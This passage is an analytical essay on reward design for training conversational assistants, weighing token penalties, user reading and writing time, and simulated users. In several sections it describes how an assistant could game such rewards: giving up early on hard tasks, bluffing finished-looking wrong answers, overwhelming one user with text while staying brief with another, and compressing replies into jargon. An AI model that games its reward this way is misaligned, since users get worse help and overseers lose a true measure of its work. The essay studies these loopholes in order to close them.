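With b at 10 seconds, this threshold is 21%, as before. It rises to 39% at one minute and 71% at five minutes. A developer who charges everyone for five minutes trains an assistant that will guess even when the guess is 70% likely to be wrong and the user is sitting at the screen. The account then works almost like a pure turn penalty, although it also charges for reading and writing. If the developer instead charges everyone for 10 seconds, people who check messages between other jobs will get questions they would rather not have.

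No single b is right for both kinds of user, and the other rates vary as well. Someone on a phone types slowly, and a programmer fills in a skeleton faster than a shop manager does. The task matters too, since mistakes do more harm in some tasks than in others.

Stating the relative weights of assistant output and user labor in the assistant's instructions, as Berant and colleagues did, seems the right general approach, but real users rarely know how they would weigh the two. A developer could instead give each simulated user hidden weights, have them drop hints, such as mentioning that they're on a phone or about to go into a meeting, and compute the reward from the hidden weights. The reward would then favor picking up on the hints, and the assistant couldn't increase it by assuming convenient weights.

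### Charges that stop growing

Wu and colleagues cap CollabLLM's token penalty at 1 to keep it in balance with the other parts of the reward, and Zeng and colleagues also cap their token penalties. The table compares the length at which each penalty stops growing with the average conversation length, for the three assistants in CollabLLM's tests and the four versions that Zeng and colleagues trained with hidden drafts. For CollabLLM, the length at which the penalty stops growing is 1 divided by the penalty per token.

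| Reward | Task | Charge stops growing at | Assistant tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | Documents | 10,000 | 2,000–2,490 |
| | Code | 2,000 | 1,310–1,590 |
| | Math | 2,000 | 2,370–3,400 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Math | 1,024 | 290–871 |
| | Coding | 600 | 460–571 |
| | Writing | 900 | 960–1,396 |

CollabLLM's limit on the token penalty matters most in math. Without the limit, the penalty would be 1.70 points for the original model's 3,400 tokens and 1.19 for the trained assistant's 2,370. With it, both penalties are exactly 1, so using 1,030 fewer tokens doesn't reduce the penalty, at least in conversations of average length.

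The limit also rewards uneven output. Two conversations of 2,000 tokens each incur a total charge of 2 points, while one of 500 and one of 3,500 incur 1.25 for the same amount of text. An assistant could lower its total charge by being brief with one user and overwhelming another with text.

In the writing task, all four versions that Zeng and colleagues compared wrote more on average than the charge counts. They describe the limits as per-turn budgets but apply them to the conversation's total, so an assistant reaches the limit early and any further text adds nothing to the charge. The effort charge still shortened the text when combined with prediction training. About half of that drop came from fewer turns, and the charge for turns, unlike the one for assistant tokens, keeps growing until the conversation reaches its limit of six turns.

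Lowering CollabLLM's penalty per token would be better than simply removing its limit on the total penalty. If only the limit were removed, a math conversation of 3,400 tokens would lose more than a correct answer is worth, and an assistant could score higher by saying almost nothing. verl's math example deducts 0.0001 per token and mentions no limit. At that rate, the same conversation would lose 0.34 points, and every further token would still add to the penalty.

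### Failing cheaply

A plain token penalty applies to failures as well as successes, so the best-scoring failure is the shortest one. Suppose a full attempt at a hard task takes 600 tokens and succeeds one time in ten. The attempt scores 0.1v − 600λ on average, where v is the value of the task and λ is the penalty per token, while giving up at once scores about zero. Giving up therefore scores better whenever the penalty on 600 tokens exceeds a tenth of the task's value. Once the assistant stops trying, it produces no successes for training to reinforce.

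Researchers have run into this problem when shortening the hidden reasoning of math models. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) reports that a penalty that eases off when answers get too short avoids the training collapse that a fixed penalty can cause, and still cuts length by more than half at similar accuracy. A simpler remedy is to penalize length only in correct answers. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a right answer earns 1 minus a small length penalty, and a wrong one earns 0 regardless of length. The attempt in the example is then worth 0.1(v − 600λ), which is more than the zero earned by giving up whenever a right answer is worth more than its penalty.

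*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares the two designs directly. The model was more accurate and gave shorter answers when only correct answers could earn the brevity reward than when all answers could. According to the paper, rewarding short wrong answers treats them as equal to long right ones, which gives the model a muddled signal.

*Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie et al., 2026) adds two more conditions. Its length penalty begins only after accuracy in training is improving steadily, and it doesn't apply to answers within a set margin of the shortest correct one. On logic problems, average length over training fell by 40% while performance rose by 14 points. On math problems, length fell by 33% with no loss in performance. The margin would be useful for an assistant because it leaves room for explanation beyond the bare answer. But a developer would have to measure it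 from the reply with the lowest combined total of assistant output and user labor, because the shortest reply marked correct may be the one that leaves the most work to the user.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because it comes from problems with checkable answers and from reasoning that users mostly don't read. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) adds that nobody had explained why correct-only penalties resist collapse, or worked out when they might still be unstable. A model can also skip steps and still reach the right answer. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a forum post on training small models with a length penalty on math, reports a greater tendency to be lazy and take shortcuts, but describes this as not too concerning.

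Some designs still favor short failed replies over long ones. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty starts as a reply nears the maximum length, and for a right answer it is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. On a problem the model solves a tenth of the time, a right answer gets a tenth of the penalty and a wrong one gets all of it, so when the model is likely to fail, it should still end its reply early. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to a reply that runs past the limit, which is worse than the score for an ordinary wrong answer. If a developer treated a conversation that runs out of turns the same way, an assistant near the limit would score better by submitting any guess than by asking for information it needed.

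Penalizing only correct answers makes sense for computing but not for user labor, because it would treat a user who answers ten questions and gets nothing the same as one whose assistant gave up at once. A better reward would penalize use of the user's time whether or not the task succeeds, and penalize computing only when it does. The assistant may then decline some tasks early, which is often what the user would want. For example, if a working script would save 600 seconds and the assistant has a 10% chance of writing one, the script would save 60 seconds on average but take 120 seconds to read.

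A wrong answer presented as finished should also score lower than an honest refusal. If both score zero, a bluff with any chance of success has the higher expected reward, and whoever relies on it has to deal with the errors. Documents aren't simply right or wrong, so the developer has to choose a pass mark. The penalty will then push down any quality above that mark.

### Simulated users who never leave

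In training, a language model does the user's labor, and it takes in a 1,200-token reply as readily as a 30-token question. Wu and colleagues tried to make their simulated user more lifelike. They instructed it to make occasional mistakes, warned that a less knowledgeable user might miss an incorrect statement, and let it end the chat if the assistant couldn't help any further. But they didn't instruct it to skim long replies or to leave because the assistant kept asking questions.

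Users who give up can change which reply is best. Suppose a share h of real users give up whenever the assistant needs a reply from them, and then write the whole script themselves in 600 seconds. The expected time for asking rises from 156 seconds to 156 + 450h. For guessing, it rises from 188 seconds to only 188 + 172h, because most users never have to reply. Guessing is faster once h is above about 11.5%, but an assistant trained with a simulated user who always answers would still learn to ask.

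In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of user simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the simulated user. Some simulators were language models instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model after training on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Two other models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

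In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons against the untrained one, not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. The table also includes results from WildBench, which uses conversations from real users and a checklist for each reply. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of the checklist items.

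| Simulated user in training | Wins against untrained, people | Wins against untrained, WildBench | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 51% | 55% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | | 60% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | | 61% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 58% | 68% | 61.5% |

Adding personas, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers, helped but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator didn't clearly help. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68% to 75%.

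The weakest simulator in this study resembles the one behind CollabLLM, and both sets of instructions share a sentence telling the user not to be too detailed. Yet people who worked with CollabLLM finished sooner. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Wu and colleagues trained on specific tasks, each with its own score, while Suh and colleagues trained on open-ended chat. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was also largest in creative writing and was not statistically significant in math or coding, where the assistant's success depends less on how it handles the user.

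In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained user simulators on WildChat. The simulators rate each assistant reply from 1 to 5 before answering it. Their 12-billion-parameter simulator scored 0.86 on a measure of how closely the text matches real users' writing, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.51 for a prompted model of the same size. Assistants trained with the ratings as the reward were about as good as those trained with separate judges, and training them took less than half the computing.

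At all three sizes, the simulator fine-tuned with the ratings matched the timing of real users' complaints slightly less well than one fine-tuned without them. Naous and colleagues attribute the difference to complaints that the rating simulator failed to make. A simulated user who lets errors pass more often than people do makes wrong guesses seem less of a burden on users than they are.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the training ratings from the logs, and Naous and colleagues restricted the simulator's thoughts to faults that a user could realistically notice. This makes the simulator more like a person, but an answer can get full marks despite an error that nobody would notice. A reward that uses such ratings therefore still needs a separate test of whether the answer is right.

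Neither study assigns a value to the user's time. Fine-tuning on chat logs can teach a simulator what people write, but the logs don't show whether someone read the whole reply, whether they left satisfied, or how long they worked afterward, so those figures have to come from timing people.

### What slips through

Even with sensible rates, a charge per token treats all text as equally easy to read. Suppose an assistant compresses a 400-token explanation into 250 tokens of jargon and abbreviations, and the user's reading slows from 0.2 seconds a token to 0.4. Reading time rises from 80 seconds to 100, while the charge falls by more than a third. A simulated reader won't slow down, so testing with one can't reveal the problem. Developers could time people reading a sample of replies and train a model to predict reading time, although an assistant might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

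Packing several questions into one message also reduces the total under a charge per reply. With the timings from the spreadsheet example, five questions take 140 seconds of the user's time in one message and 180 in separate messages, so batching saves time if the assistant needs all five answers. But if the first answer would have made three of the others unnecessary, asking two questions in turn takes only 72 seconds. A charge per reply still favors the batch, even though it takes nearly twice as long. Charging for the words the user reads and writes mostly fixes this.

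Checking is harder to count than reading because it leaves no trace in the conversation. Someone might spend three minutes looking through the cleaned customer list for names that still appear twice. The assistant could spare them most of that by reporting how many rows the script removed and showing a few examples, which would add perhaps 40 tokens and 8 seconds of reading. If the account counts reading but not checking, it penalizes the assistant for including this evidence and may increase the checking users have to do.

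Hidden drafts, by contrast, use computing to save the user work. In Zeng and colleagues' coding task, a round that used the full allowance of drafts and predictions would take 5,632 tokens. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, that costs 28 cents, or 34 seconds of the user's time at $30 an hour, so the drafts are worthwhile if they save the user about one question.

If hidden tokens carry no penalty, nothing discourages the assistant from writing several drafts when one would do. The rules that decide whether a predicted reply sounds dissatisfied also flag too many replies. In one set of simulated user replies, they flagged about 20% of those responding to correct math answers, so even perfect predictions would trigger some needless revisions.

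### A specimen reward and its test

A reward that met these requirements could measure everything in seconds of the user's time:

S(V − cT) − HE − U

U = 0.2R + W + bN + L + K

As before, R, W and L are the numbers of tokens the user reads, writes in messages, and writes alone afterward, and N is the number of replies. K is the time spent checking. S is 1 if the final result is what the user meant, and V is the time the user would have needed to do the job without help. T is the total number of assistant tokens, including hidden ones, and c is the price of computing. E is 1 if the user ends up with a wrong result that the assistant presented as finished, and H is the resulting harm.

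For the spreadsheet example, V is 600 seconds. At OpenAI's price and $30 an hour, c is 0.006 seconds per token. If users notice every wrong guess, and checking takes equally long for every reply and so drops out of the comparison, the rewards are:

| Reply | User returns in 10 s | In 90 s | In 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 407 | 375 | 291 |
| Ask first | 440 | 360 | 150 |
| Both meanings | 353 | 353 | 353 |
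| Skeleton | 119 | 119 | 119 |

A different reply scores highest in each column, as it should, and the skeleton never does. Its score of 119 depends on the user being able to finish the script. If the user can't, S is 0 and the skeleton scores −30, less than a refusal. If a developer doesn't trust the simulated user to finish jobs realistically, they could give no credit for incomplete scripts, and every skeleton would then score −30.

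The numbers for H and K are the weakest part. Nobody has measured them for ordinary requests, and they surely differ between a customer list and a tax return. A developer could start with rough values from timed sessions, then double them and see how much the assistant's choices change.

Researchers could test the reward by training one model on the full version and fresh copies on versions with one part altered. Without L, the assistant should leave more placeholders, provided the simulated user can still finish the script. With b fixed at 10 seconds, it should ask too much of people who are slow to return. Capping the reading charge should lead to replies that run past the cap, and setting H to zero should produce more confident wrong answers. If a change doesn't have its predicted effect, the loophole it opens matters less than the arithmetic suggests.

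Simulated users can screen most of these variants, but the main comparison needs timed sessions in which people finish the same job. Some would wait at the screen and others would work on a second task before coming back, so that return time varied by design. A follow-up a week later would catch errors nobody noticed on the day.

Such a study would have to be large. If the standard deviation of completion times is half the average, detecting a 10% difference takes about 400 people per assistant, or about 1,200 to compare the full reward, a plain token penalty and no penalty. Wu and colleagues had 201 people across three assistants. If the full reward saved people no more time and prevented no more errors than the plain token penalty, its extra terms wouldn't be worth estimating.
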